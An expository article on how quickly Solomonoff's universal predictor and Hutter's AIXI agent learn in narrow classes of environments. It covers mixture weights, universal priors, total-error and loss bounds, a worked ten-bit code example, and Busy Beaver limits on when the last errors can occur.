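# How quickly universal induction learns in a narrow class of environments

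## What a universal learner is and what makes a class narrow

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction for a learner that initially knows only that some computer program could have produced its surroundings. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. His learner considers every computable explanation of its observations at once, gives shorter explanations more weight, and updates the weights as new observations arrive. Starting in 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to create an agent called AIXI. No computer can run Solomonoff's learner or AIXI exactly, so they serve as ideals to compare practical methods against.

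The theory's central theorem bounds the learner's total prediction error over an unlimited future, and the bound grows with the length of the shortest program for the environment. The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. Suppose a universal learner will only ever meet board games. These are a tiny part of everything a computer can simulate, and a learner built for board games would start with an advantage. The size and duration of that advantage depend on a few quantities that need exact definitions.

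### Environments, weights and mixtures

An environment is a rule, possibly a random one, that produces the next observation from the history, which is everything seen and done so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives two examples. A fair coin is an environment that gives heads a probability of 0.5 after any history. A deck of cards in a fixed order is a deterministic environment. After any initial run of cards, the next card in the deck has probability 1 and every other card has probability 0. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one the learner is in, and ν for any environment that might be the true one.

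The learner starts with a class, the set of environments it considers. Each member ν has a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, which expresses how plausible ν is before the first observation, and the weights add up to 1. The theory assumes that the class contains the true environment μ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the realizable case and notes that the assumption is weak when the class is as large as the set of all computable environments.

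Once a sequence of observations $x$ has come in, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w_\nu(x)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

The term $\nu(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in environment ν. The learner uses the average ξ, called the mixture, as its predictor.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and a learner gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. The coin then lands heads three times. This run has probability 1/8 under the fair coin and 1 under the two-headed one, so the mixture gives it 1/2 · 1/8 + 1/2 · 1 = 9/16. The weight of the fair coin drops from 1/2 to (1/16)/(9/16) = 1/9, and the mixture now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/9 · 1/2 + 8/9 · 1 = 17/18. A single tail would permanently reduce the two-headed coin's weight to zero. The learner predicts from the weighted average throughout, without ever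 having to decide which coin it has.

The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, which gives $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every sequence $x$. Most of the theory follows from this inequality. It means that the probability the mixture assigns to a sequence can be smaller than the true probability by a factor of at most $1/w_\mu$, however long the sequence is. This bound depends only on $w_\mu$, the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$.

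### Complexity and the universal prior

A learner that considers every computable environment cannot give them all the same weight, because there are infinitely many. Solomonoff made the weight depend on the length of a description. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. A typical random string of a thousand digits has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string prints it. The conditional complexity $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. If an environment repeats a long irregular sequence $y$ forever, its complexity is about that of $y$, but its conditional complexity given $y$ is only the few bits needed to encode "repeat".

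Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the theory fixes a reference machine and measures all lengths on it. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other. Moving to a different machine adds at most the length of an interpreter that translates between the two. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the interpreter is short whenever both machines are natural, but they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". For any string, one can design a perverse machine on which that string has complexity 1. An interpreter of a few hundred bits makes little difference when an environment takes a million bits to describe, but it could greatly affect estimates about environments that differ from each other by only ten bits.

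The universal prior gives each computable environment ν a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, but no computable environment has a weight of zero. The weights add up to at most 1 because the reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another. The mixture that results is

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Solomonoff arrived at M by another road, one that never mentions weights. Feed the reference machine an endless series of fair coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with $x$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the answer as

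$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$, leaving out those that are merely a shorter such program with idle bits on the end. The chance that the first twenty flips spell out one particular twenty-bit program is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Short programs turn up more often, and so the preference for simplicity comes out of the coin flips without anyone having put it in.

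Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two definitions of M agree up to a constant factor, which is a constant number of bits in an estimate measured in bits. The weighted sum includes random environments, while the coin flips only run deterministic programs, but those programs can produce random output from random input. For example, one short program copies the rest of its input to the output. Since the rest of the input is coin flips, the output is exactly what a fair coin would have produced. Some programs stop printing without ever halting, so the probabilities M gives to the possible next symbols can add up to slightly less than 1. Hutter treats this as harmless and correctable.

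### The AIXI rule

Many learners act as well as observe. In each cycle an agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r$. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. An environment is passive if the learner's outputs do not change what happens next, and active if they do. Weather forecasting is passive because a forecast may affect the forecaster's reward but does not affect the weather.

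For active environments Hutter extends M so that each program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts in reply. With $h$ for the history before cycle $k$ and $m$ for the last cycle the agent cares about, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;M(e_k\dots e_m\mid h,\,a_k\dots a_m).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. It adds up the rewards in one possible future and multiplies the total by the probability that M assigns to that future's percepts, given the history and the actions. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses to an action, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then choose the best action. Working back from cycle $m$ to cycle $k$ gives every action available now a score, and AIXI takes the action with the highest score. Equivalently, AIXI keeps only the programs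 that would have reproduced the history so far, weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average of total reward across them.

The rule includes rewards up to cycle $m$ because maximising only the next reward can lead to poor decisions. Hutter notes that an agent that did this would play very badly in a series of chess games where the only reward comes with a win. He considers the choice of $m$ the only significant arbitrary element in the model. Leike avoids a fixed last cycle by discounting, so that later rewards count for less.

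### What makes a class narrow

A class is narrow when it has a short description and contains few of all computable environments. One example is the class of sequences that repeat a block of ten bits forever. Another is the class of environments that consist of a series of chess games against an opponent who starts afresh each time. Hutter calls environments like these chess games factorizable, meaning that their cycles divide into independent episodes. A narrow class may be infinite, and its members may be complex. For example, the class of sequences that repeat a block of a million bits is as easy to describe as the ten-bit class, but specifying almost any one of its members takes about a million bits.

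Anyone who knew the class in advance could use a class prior, which spreads its weight over that class alone. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend choosing the smallest class that is sure to contain the true environment. Weights must add up to 1, so every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight from the relevant ones. They say the lost weight does no harm in the long run, when observations outweigh the prior, but can matter a good deal in the short run.

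A universal learner cannot take this advice because it isn't told the class. Even if every sequence in the class repeats a ten-bit block, after three repetitions M still gives some weight to a program that prints the block three times and then prints the digits of π. The learner has to use the same data to learn both what kind of class it is dealing with and which member of that class it has met.

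### A running example with 1,024 codes

For example, a small class might consist of environments that each have a fixed ten-bit code, such as 1011001110. It contains $2^{10}$ = 1,024 deterministic environments, one for each possible code. A class prior would assign each a weight of 1/1,024. The universal prior assigns most of them less, because it also gives weight to everything outside the class. Its weights within the class are also unequal, since 0000000000 may well have a shorter program than 1011001110.

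In the passive version the code repeats forever as a sequence of bits:

1011001110 1011001110 1011001110 …

The spaces are only for readability. At each step the learner assigns a probability to the next bit and then receives that bit, whatever it predicted.

In the active version, the agent enters a whole ten-bit code each round and receives a reward of 1 if the code is right and 0 if it is wrong. It does not find out how many bits were correct, or which. This is called reward-only feedback, because it shows how well the chosen action did and nothing about the others. A wrong entry does no permanent harm, and an agent that finds the code can enter it every round from then on and collect the reward. Hutter uses a similar set-up called OnlyOne, in which one output from a large set earns the reward in every cycle. He considers only rewarded outputs that are about as complex as the size of the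 set allows, whereas the 1,024 codes also include simple ones.

Both versions hide the same ten bits. They differ in what an agent gets to see after each guess.

### What can converge, and what it costs

"The learner converges" can mean at least three things, and in active environments they come apart.

Next-step predictions converge when the probabilities M gives to the next percept approach those of μ. Hutter shows that, for the actions the agent actually takes, this happens with probability 1 in any computable environment, including active ones.

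The agent's estimate of a policy's value can also converge. This value is the policy's expected reward from now on, usually with later rewards discounted. Leike proves that, for any policy and any environment in the class, the mixture's estimate of the policy's value approaches the true value if the agent follows that policy. This is a form of own-policy convergence, in which predictions become accurate for the actions the agent takes, but perhaps not for those it avoids.

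Neither result guarantees that the agent's choice of action converges to the best one. An agent in the active version could enter 0000000000 every round while the code is 1011001110. It would soon predict its next reward (zero) almost perfectly and value its own policy correctly (also zero), but it would still earn nothing. AIXI is not designed to follow such a fixed policy, but the same problem can arise for any agent, because one that underrates an alternative may never try it and so may never discover the error. Hutter also mentions a milder obstacle. When two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error in M can lead the agent to choose the wrong one, though it then loses very little reward. A more desirable guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which means that the value of the agent's behaviour approaches the best achievable in the true environment, but it does not guarantee how quickly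 this happens.

Learning speed can be measured in observations, trials or computation. Observations are the symbols the learner receives, trials are the rounds in which an agent acts and bears the consequences, and computation is the work done between one symbol and the next. Reading the records of a thousand chess games uses observations, while playing a thousand games uses trials. In the passive code example, each step uses one observation and no trials, because the true bit appears even after a bad prediction. In the active example, each trial gives the agent one bit of feedback.

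Regret and sample complexity, two standard measures in the literature that Leike reviews, are about trials. Regret is the reward that the best policy would have collected minus the reward that the agent collected. Sample complexity is a limit, holding with a chosen probability, on the number of steps at which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen margin. Computation belongs to a separate problem that Leike calls planning, in which the environment is fully known and the difficulty is finding a good policy with limited resources. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and the opponent has nothing left to learn about the environment but may still be unable to work out the best move. With unlimited computation, as Hutter observes, optimal chess is trivial. The definitions of M and AIXI put no limit on computation, so theorems about how fast they learn measure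 speed only in observations and trials.

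## Bounding the total number of prediction errors

In a passive environment, each new symbol tests every hypothesis at once, and the result doesn't depend on what the learner predicted. The bounds on total error come from tracking how much weight remains after these tests. Deterministic environments are the simplest case, because a single symbol can refute a wrong program.

### Halving the surviving weight

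Suppose for now that every hypothesis is a deterministic program and that the learner must name the next bit instead of giving a probability for it. The learner adds up the weights of the programs that predict 0 and of those that predict 1, then names the bit with the larger total. When the true bit arrives, the learner deletes every program that got it wrong and leaves the other weights unchanged.

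The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the surviving weight was behind the wrong bit, and the learner deletes all of it. After $k$ mistakes, at most $2^{-k}$ is left. But the true program never gets a bit wrong, so its original weight $w_\mu$ is always part of what is left. Hence $2^{-k}\ge w_\mu$, or

$$k\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

Under the universal prior, $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the learner makes at most about $K(\mu)$ mistakes. If the shortest program for an endless sequence is 300 bits long, the learner makes at most about 300 mistakes, however long it predicts. The actual number can be much lower, since the total weight often falls after correct predictions too.

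The full mixture also contains random environments, which a single symbol usually cannot rule out. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* covers them by tracking ξ, the mixture probability of the whole sequence so far. When the learner predicts the wrong symbol, the mixture must have given that symbol at least as much probability as the right one. The right symbol therefore had probability at most 1/2, so ξ falls by at least half when it arrives. Since ξ never increases and never falls below $w_\mu$, the learner can make at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ errors. The argument works for any finite alphabet.

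The same reasoning limits the learner's total log loss. This loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability ξ gave to the whole sequence, and it is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits. Each mistake adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ mistakes.

Leike's thesis gives a larger constant for the same situation, 2 ln 2, or about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program. This doesn't conflict with the smaller figure, because it comes from applying a general theorem about random environments to a deterministic one, where the theorem's bound is slightly loose. Leike also gives the halving argument, and Hutter calls the general theorem's figure the weaker of the two. For a 300-bit program, the upper bound is 416 mistakes by the general theorem and 300 by the halving argument.

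### Counting errors in the code example

The passive code example, with the class prior's equal weights on the 1,024 codes, shows how close the learner can come to this limit. Half of the codes start with 0 and half with 1, so the mixture gives each value of the first bit a probability of 1/2. Whichever value arrives, 512 codes remain. These split evenly on the second bit, which leaves 256, and the halving continues until only the true code remains after the tenth bit. From the eleventh bit onwards, the mixture gives every true bit a probability of 1.

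Each of the first ten bits adds one bit of log loss and the rest add none, so the total log loss is exactly 10 bits for every code. The number of mistakes depends on the code. The first ten predictions are all ties, so a learner that breaks ties by predicting 0 makes one mistake for each 1 in the code. It makes six mistakes on 1011001110, none on 0000000000 and ten on 1111111111. If all codes are equally likely, the expected number of mistakes is five.

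Breaking ties differently would not improve the guarantee. For any fixed rule, one can build a code whose bit at each of the ten positions is the opposite of the one the rule predicts. Any such rule can therefore make $\log_2 1{,}024=10$ mistakes on a class of 1,024 sequences, the most that the halving argument allows. Hutter uses a combinatorial argument to show that the limit is sharp in this sense for equal weights.

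A learner can protect itself from such a code by guessing at random, choosing each symbol with the probability the mixture gives it. If the true symbol has probability $p$, the chance of a mistake is $1-p$, which is at most $-\ln p$. Summing over the sequence gives at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ expected mistakes, or about 0.69 per bit of program. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* obtains the same limit as a special case of a theorem about random environments. In the code example the limit is 6.9, and the randomising learner makes exactly five mistakes in expectation on every code, including the one that defeats the fixed rule.

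### How evidence works against random hypotheses

The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives every finite series of tosses a positive probability, so no series can refute it. Evidence can count against it only by lowering its weight relative to hypotheses that gave the same tosses a higher probability.

Suppose the true coin lands heads two times in three and the only rival hypothesis is a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the true coin by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each tail multiplies them by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so the true coin loses weight whenever a tail comes up. On average, the log odds rise by about 0.08 bits per toss, which doubles the odds roughly every 12 tosses. If the fair coin started with a thousand times as much weight, the true coin would need around 120 tosses to catch up. Noise makes learning much slower here than with the repeating code, where a single bit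 halves the number of codes left.

Bad luck can mislead the learner for a while, but only with limited probability. For any rival ν, the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) averages at most 1 over the sequences x that μ produces. So at any given time, the probability that a particular rival ν has assigned the observed sequence at least 1,000 times the probability that μ did is at most one in 1,000.

The total number of mistakes is no longer finite. Even someone who knew the coin's exact bias would predict heads every time and be wrong on a third of the tosses. A fair measure of the learner has to compare it with this informed predictor, and the easiest way is to compare the probabilities they assign.

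### A proof for random environments

The proof starts from the earlier inequality $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ symbols and $x_{<t}$ for everything before step $t$. Dividing and taking logarithms gives, for every sequence that μ can produce,

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss minus the log loss of the informed predictor. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

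$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

A single term can be negative, since the mixture is sometimes luckier than the informed predictor. But the average of the term over the next symbol, drawn with its true probability, cannot be. This average is the divergence (also called relative entropy) at step $t$:

$$d_t=\sum_a\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\log_2\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

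It is zero when the two predictors agree exactly and positive otherwise. Averaging over everything μ might produce, with $\mathbf{E}$ for the average, turns the limit on the log ratio into a limit on total divergence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}\,d_t\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $n$, so the limit holds for an unlimited future.

The last step goes from divergence to the difference between the probabilities themselves. For a binary sequence, let μ give the next bit a probability $y$ of being 1 and let the mixture give it $z$. The squared differences for 0 and 1 are equal and add up to $2(y-z)^2$. The claim is that this never exceeds $\ln 2$ times the divergence in bits. To check it, fix $y$ and let $f(z)$ be $\ln 2\cdot d_t-2(y-z)^2$. Then $f(y)=0$, and the slope is

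$$f'(z)=(z-y)\left(\frac{1}{z(1-z)}-4\right).$$

Since $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4, the second bracket is never negative. Therefore $f$ falls until $z$ reaches $y$ and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero.

Larger alphabets need one more idea, which Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, supplies. He puts the symbols that the mixture rates at least as highly as μ does in one group and the remaining symbols in another. Merging each group into a single symbol cannot increase the divergence, and it cannot decrease the sum of squared differences, so the binary inequality settles the general case. Summing over all steps gives

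$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_a\big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\le\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

With the universal prior, the right side is $K(\mu)\ln 2$ up to a constant, because the weights are defined only approximately.

### Solomonoff's theorem

Solomonoff proved the binary version of this result in 1978. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) restates it with a total half as large, because he counts only the error in the probability of a 1, not the equal error in the probability of a 0. He also rescales M at each step so that the probabilities of the two bits sum to 1. Peter Gács showed that the theorem holds without this rescaling, but Solomonoff reports that the limit is then much larger.

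The theorem implies a limit on the number of bad predictions. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most about 35. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of steps with errors that large is at most about 3,500, out of infinitely many. The bound does not determine where in the sequence these steps fall.

The limit on total errors depends on the complexity of the whole environment, including anything that happens late. Solomonoff imagines asking a learner questions about algebra until it makes very few errors and then switching to linguistics. The learner would probably make more errors after the switch, and the theorem allows this. An environment that answers questions on both subjects has a longer program than one that answers only algebra questions, and the extra length raises the limit enough to cover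 the new errors.

The proof also works when the true environment is missing from the class, provided that some member of the class is close to it. Hutter shows that if the total divergence between the true environment and that member never exceeds a constant, the limit rises by that constant. This condition is demanding, since even a good model can fail it. A fair coin is a good model of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, but the divergence between them grows to nearly 290 bits over a million tosses.

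### From probabilities to mistakes

Hutter points out that Solomonoff's theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a learner with accurate probabilities will make few mistakes. Suppose the informed predictor's chance of a mistake at step $n$ were $1/n^2$ and the universal learner's were $1/n$. The squares of the differences would have a finite sum, as the theorem requires, but the expected number of mistakes would be finite for the informed predictor and infinite for the universal learner.

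Hutter closed the gap by comparing the mistakes directly. Let both predictors always name the symbol they consider most probable. Write $E_n^{\mu}$ for the number of mistakes the informed predictor expects in the first $n$ steps, $E_n^{\xi}$ for the number the learner expects, and $S_n$ for the total squared error up to that point. Then

$$E_n^{\xi}-E_n^{\mu}\le S_n+\sqrt{4E_n^{\mu}S_n+S_n^2},\qquad\text{with}\quad S_n\le\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

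The learner can do worse than the informed predictor only at steps where the two predict different symbols. If the true probabilities of those symbols differ by $g$, the learner's choice adds $g$ expected mistakes. The mixture must have ranked the symbols in the wrong order or tied them, so its squared error at that step is at least $g^2/2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the values of $g$ over $Q$ such steps sum to at most $\sqrt{2QS_n}$. At least one predictor is wrong whenever they disagree, so $Q$ is on average at most $E_n^{\xi}+E_n^{\mu}$. Substituting this for $Q$ and solving for $E_n^{\xi}$ gives the result.

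In a deterministic environment $E_n^{\mu}$ is zero and the formula reduces to $2S_n$, which gives the figure of 1.4 mistakes per bit. In a random environment the square-root term eventually becomes the largest part of the bound. Suppose $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits and the informed predictor is wrong a third of the time. After 30,000 steps it has made about 10,000 mistakes, and the learner can have made at most about 1,740 more. After three million steps the learner's excess can be as large as 16,700, which is only 1.7% of the informed predictor's million mistakes. The formula allows the excess to grow without limit, but the ratio between the two totals approaches 1.

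Hutter shows that no predictor can beat this bound in general, because for any predictor there is some class containing an environment in which its errors essentially reach the bound. In these worst cases, the symbols are almost equally likely. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, predicting the wrong symbol adds only 0.02 expected errors each time, but the learner may need a very long time to learn which symbol is more likely.

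The learner does much better without near ties. Leike proves that if the true probability of each bit always differs from 1/2 by at least ε, the learner's expected excess is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)/\varepsilon$, which has no square root and does not grow over time. In the last example, if the informed predictor's chance of a mistake is exactly a third at every step, the difference is 1/6 and the learner is expected to make at most about 420 extra mistakes in total.

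### Losses and a game with two dice

Some mistakes matter more than others. Hutter therefore extends the result to decisions whose losses lie between 0 and 1. In his example, carrying an umbrella costs 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while wearing sunglasses costs nothing in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice as soon as the chance of rain exceeds one in eight, so someone who only wants to keep losses down doesn't need an exact forecast. If $L_n^{\xi}$ and $L_n^{\mu}$ are the total expected losses of the learner and the informed predictor, each choosing the action with the smallest expected loss by its own probabilities, then

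$$L_n^{\xi}-L_n^{\mu}\le 2\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}}.$$

As before, the square-root term vanishes when the informed predictor loses nothing. Otherwise the learner's excess loss can grow, but more slowly than the informed predictor's own loss. The result holds only in passive environments, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions affect its environment.

Hutter also works out how long a learner would need to make money at a simple game. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and a second die has the colours reversed. In each round the dealer picks a die by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. The player pays $3 to guess the colour and receives $5 for a correct guess, so guessing is profitable if fewer than two guesses in five are wrong. A player who knew the rule would name the likelier colour, be wrong a third of the time and earn an average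 of 33 cents a round. If the same player instead guessed at random, naming each colour with its true probability, they would be wrong four times in nine and lose an average of about 22 cents a round.

A universal learner that names the more likely colour has to infer the rule from the results. Hutter calculates from his general formula that the learner's expected total profit is positive after about $330\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ rounds, or 229 rounds per bit of complexity. That is about 4,600 rounds if the dice and the rule together take 20 bits to describe. Hutter notes that the true number may be smaller, and Leike's result confirms this. The true probabilities in this game always differ from 1/2 by 1/6, so the learner makes at most $6\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ extra mistakes. The informed player's margin is 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15 of a mistake per round, which offsets the extra mistakes after $90\ln 2\cdot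 K(\mu)$ rounds, or about 1,250 rounds for the 20-bit game. Both figures leave out the constant in the definition of the universal prior, which could matter a good deal when the complexity is only 20 bits.

### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

None of these results requires the learner to identify the true environment. If two hypotheses have assigned the same probability to everything observed so far, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights is the same as in the prior. Two different programs that print the same infinite sequence therefore keep their initial ratio forever. This does not make predictions worse, because the programs always agree about the next symbol.

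Random environments can be inseparable in a less obvious way. For example, one coin might always be fair, while another is fair until it lands heads a hundred times in a row and always lands heads after that. No number of tosses will change the ratio of their weights unless such a run occurs.

Other hypotheses agree only up to a certain point, like the program that repeats the ten-bit code forever and the one that switches to the digits of π after three repetitions. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the prior gives the first about a million times as much weight. This ratio is unchanged after thirty bits, because both programs have made the same predictions so far.

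## Estimating when the errors occur

A limit on total error doesn't show when learning is finished. In the earlier example of a 100-bit environment, the expected number of steps with an error above 0.1 was at most about 3,500. If errors could only shrink, these steps would all come first and the learner would be reliable from about step 3,500 onwards. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, points out that errors may grow again, so the limit doesn't show which steps have large errors. For the same reason, he rejects a textbook's claim that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t.

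A simple family of environments shows how late an error can come. Each environment prints $l$ zeros and then ones forever. Its complexity is about $K(l)$, because only $l$ distinguishes it from the others. If $l = 10^{100}$, the description is very short, so the limit on total error is low, but the learner still makes a mistake after $10^{100}$ zeros.

Some narrower classes allow statements about the error at a particular step. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the example of independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as tosses of one coin. After $n$ draws, the error in the estimated probabilities is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. They add that no useful statement of this kind is possible for M, because M is universal.

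### Predicting an endless run of zeros

The sequence 000… has one of the shortest programs of all, so a universal learner should find it easy. After $n$ zeros, the probability that M gives to a 1 is

$$M(1\mid 0^n)=\frac{M(0^n1)}{M(0^n)},$$

where $0^n$ stands for $n$ zeros in a row. The denominator never falls below a fixed positive number, because the short program that prints zeros forever always contributes to it. The size of the doubt therefore depends on the numerator.

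One program that contributes to the numerator prints $n$ zeros and then a one. It consists of a description of $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits, and a few fixed instructions. The numerator is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$.

$M(0^n1)$ also cannot be much larger than $2^{-K(n)}$. No sequence can begin with both $0^n1$ and $0^m1$ for different $n$ and $m$, so the probabilities M gives to these beginnings add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate each of these probabilities from below. The coding theorem, a standard result, then implies that $n$ has a program of about $\log_2(1/M(0^n1))$ bits. If $M(0^n1)$ were much larger than $2^{-K(n)}$, this program would be shorter than the shortest program for $n$, which is impossible. So the doubt after $n$ zeros is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on $n$.

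This doubt doesn't fall steadily, because some large numbers have short descriptions. A typical 20-bit number has no description much shorter than its own digits, and a program also needs a few bits to mark where the digits end. If the program takes 25 bits in total, the doubt at that number is about one in 33 million. The number $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) is larger than any 20-bit number but much easier to describe. If its shortest program takes 10 bits, the doubt after $2^{20}$ zeros is about one in a thousand. The number $2^{2^{20}}$ has more than 315,000 digits. If its shortest program takes only 5 bits more than the one for $2^{20}$, the doubt there is about one in 33,000, still about a thousand times the doubt at a typical 20-bit number. The exact figures depend on the reference machine.

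Rathmanner and Hutter defend greater caution after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093. They argue that many natural and artificial processes follow simple rules, so a change is more likely after a simple number of steps. They also note that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen. Averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks in caution.

The same pattern appears in every computable sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter state that the probability M does not assign to the correct $n$-th symbol is at least $2^{-K(n)}$ and at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, where the constant depends on the sequence. Some of this remaining probability belongs to programs that stop printing, so the lower limit might not hold if M were rescaled to make its probabilities add up to 1. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, conjectures that it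 would hold but leaves the question open. It does hold for the all-zeros sequence, because the program that prints $n$ zeros and then a one adds its weight to the probability of an actual symbol.

### Why the largest remaining doubt shrinks so slowly

The doubts have a finite sum, for the same reason that the weights of the universal prior do:

$$\sum_{n}2^{-K(n)}\le 1.$$

So at most 1,024 numbers have a complexity of 10 bits or less. Ignoring constant factors, the doubt reaches one in 1,024 at no more than 1,024 places in the infinite sequence.

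The last of these places can be extremely far away, and the Busy Beaver function describes how far. Its usual form gives the longest time that a halting Turing machine with a given number of states can run. The relevant version measures program length in bits and defines $BB(k)$ as the largest number that any program of at most $k$ bits can print before halting. This maximum exists because there are only finitely many such programs, but no program can compute it for every $k$.

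$BB$ eventually exceeds every computable function. For any computable function $F$, a program can produce $F(k)$ from fixed instructions for $F$ and a description of $k$, which needs at most about $2\log_2 k$ bits (about 20 bits for $k$ = 1,000). Once $k$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $k$ bits, so $BB(k)$ is at least $F(k)$.

The inverse Busy Beaver function turns this around. For a number $n$, it gives the smallest $k$ for which $BB(k)$ is at least $n$. In other words, it is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$ or some larger number. The largest doubt still to come after $n$ zeros is therefore about

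$$2^{-BB^{-1}(n)}.$$

Since $BB$ outgrows every computable function, its inverse grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The largest remaining doubt about any single future bit therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. The learner's confidence that all future bits will be zeros grows just as slowly, because the probability of a 1 somewhere later is at least as large as the probability of a 1 at the most doubtful position.

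The same function gives the latest time at which a mistake can occur in the family that switches from zeros to ones. If $l=BB(k)$, the environment has a complexity of about $k$ bits, and the learner makes a mistake after $BB(k)$ steps. Hence no computable function of an environment's complexity gives an upper bound on the time of the learner's last mistake.

A late failure requires an environment that changes late. In the all-zeros environment, the learner soon predicts 0 every time, and the probability it still gives to 1 adds only a finite amount of log loss in total, however long it persists. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that any learner that prefers simple explanations will keep failing at longer and longer intervals, and that a long record of success is thus weak evidence of reliability. The calculation also assumes unlimited computation, so that broader claim would need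 a separate argument for learners that can only run short computations.

Errors at most steps are much smaller than at the worst ones. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that in a deterministic environment the error is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps $t$. If a tenth of the first $N$ steps had errors of at least $1/t$, each of these errors would be at least $1/N$, so together they would add at least 0.1 to the total. If this kept happening for larger and larger $N$, errors at new steps would push the total past any limit. The total is finite, so the share of such steps must approach zero. In the all-zeros sequence, the exceptions are steps like $2^{20}$, whose descriptions are much shorter than their digits. These exceptions never end but become very rare, so the two results are consistent.

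### Bounding the errors still to come

Someone who has already trained a learner wants to know how many errors remain. If the data so far contain most of the information about the environment, the remaining errors should be few, even when the limit on the total is high. Chernov and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $x$ be the data so far, $l$ the number of symbols in $x$, and $s_t$ the squared error at step $t$. Then, up to an additive constant,

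$$\sum_{t=l+1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\,[s_t\mid x]\;\le\;\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2.$$

The conditional complexity $K(\mu\mid x)$ takes the place of $K(\mu)$ and is small when the data reveal the environment.

A sequence that repeats the same image illustrates the gain. The image has 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour each and no pattern, so its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and the limit on total error is of the same order. But each image counts as one symbol, and the conditional complexity of the rest of the sequence given the first image is only a few bits, so the error after the first image is at most a small constant. The squared error at any single step is at most 2, so the total is also small. In the passive code example, the first ten bits correspond to the first image.

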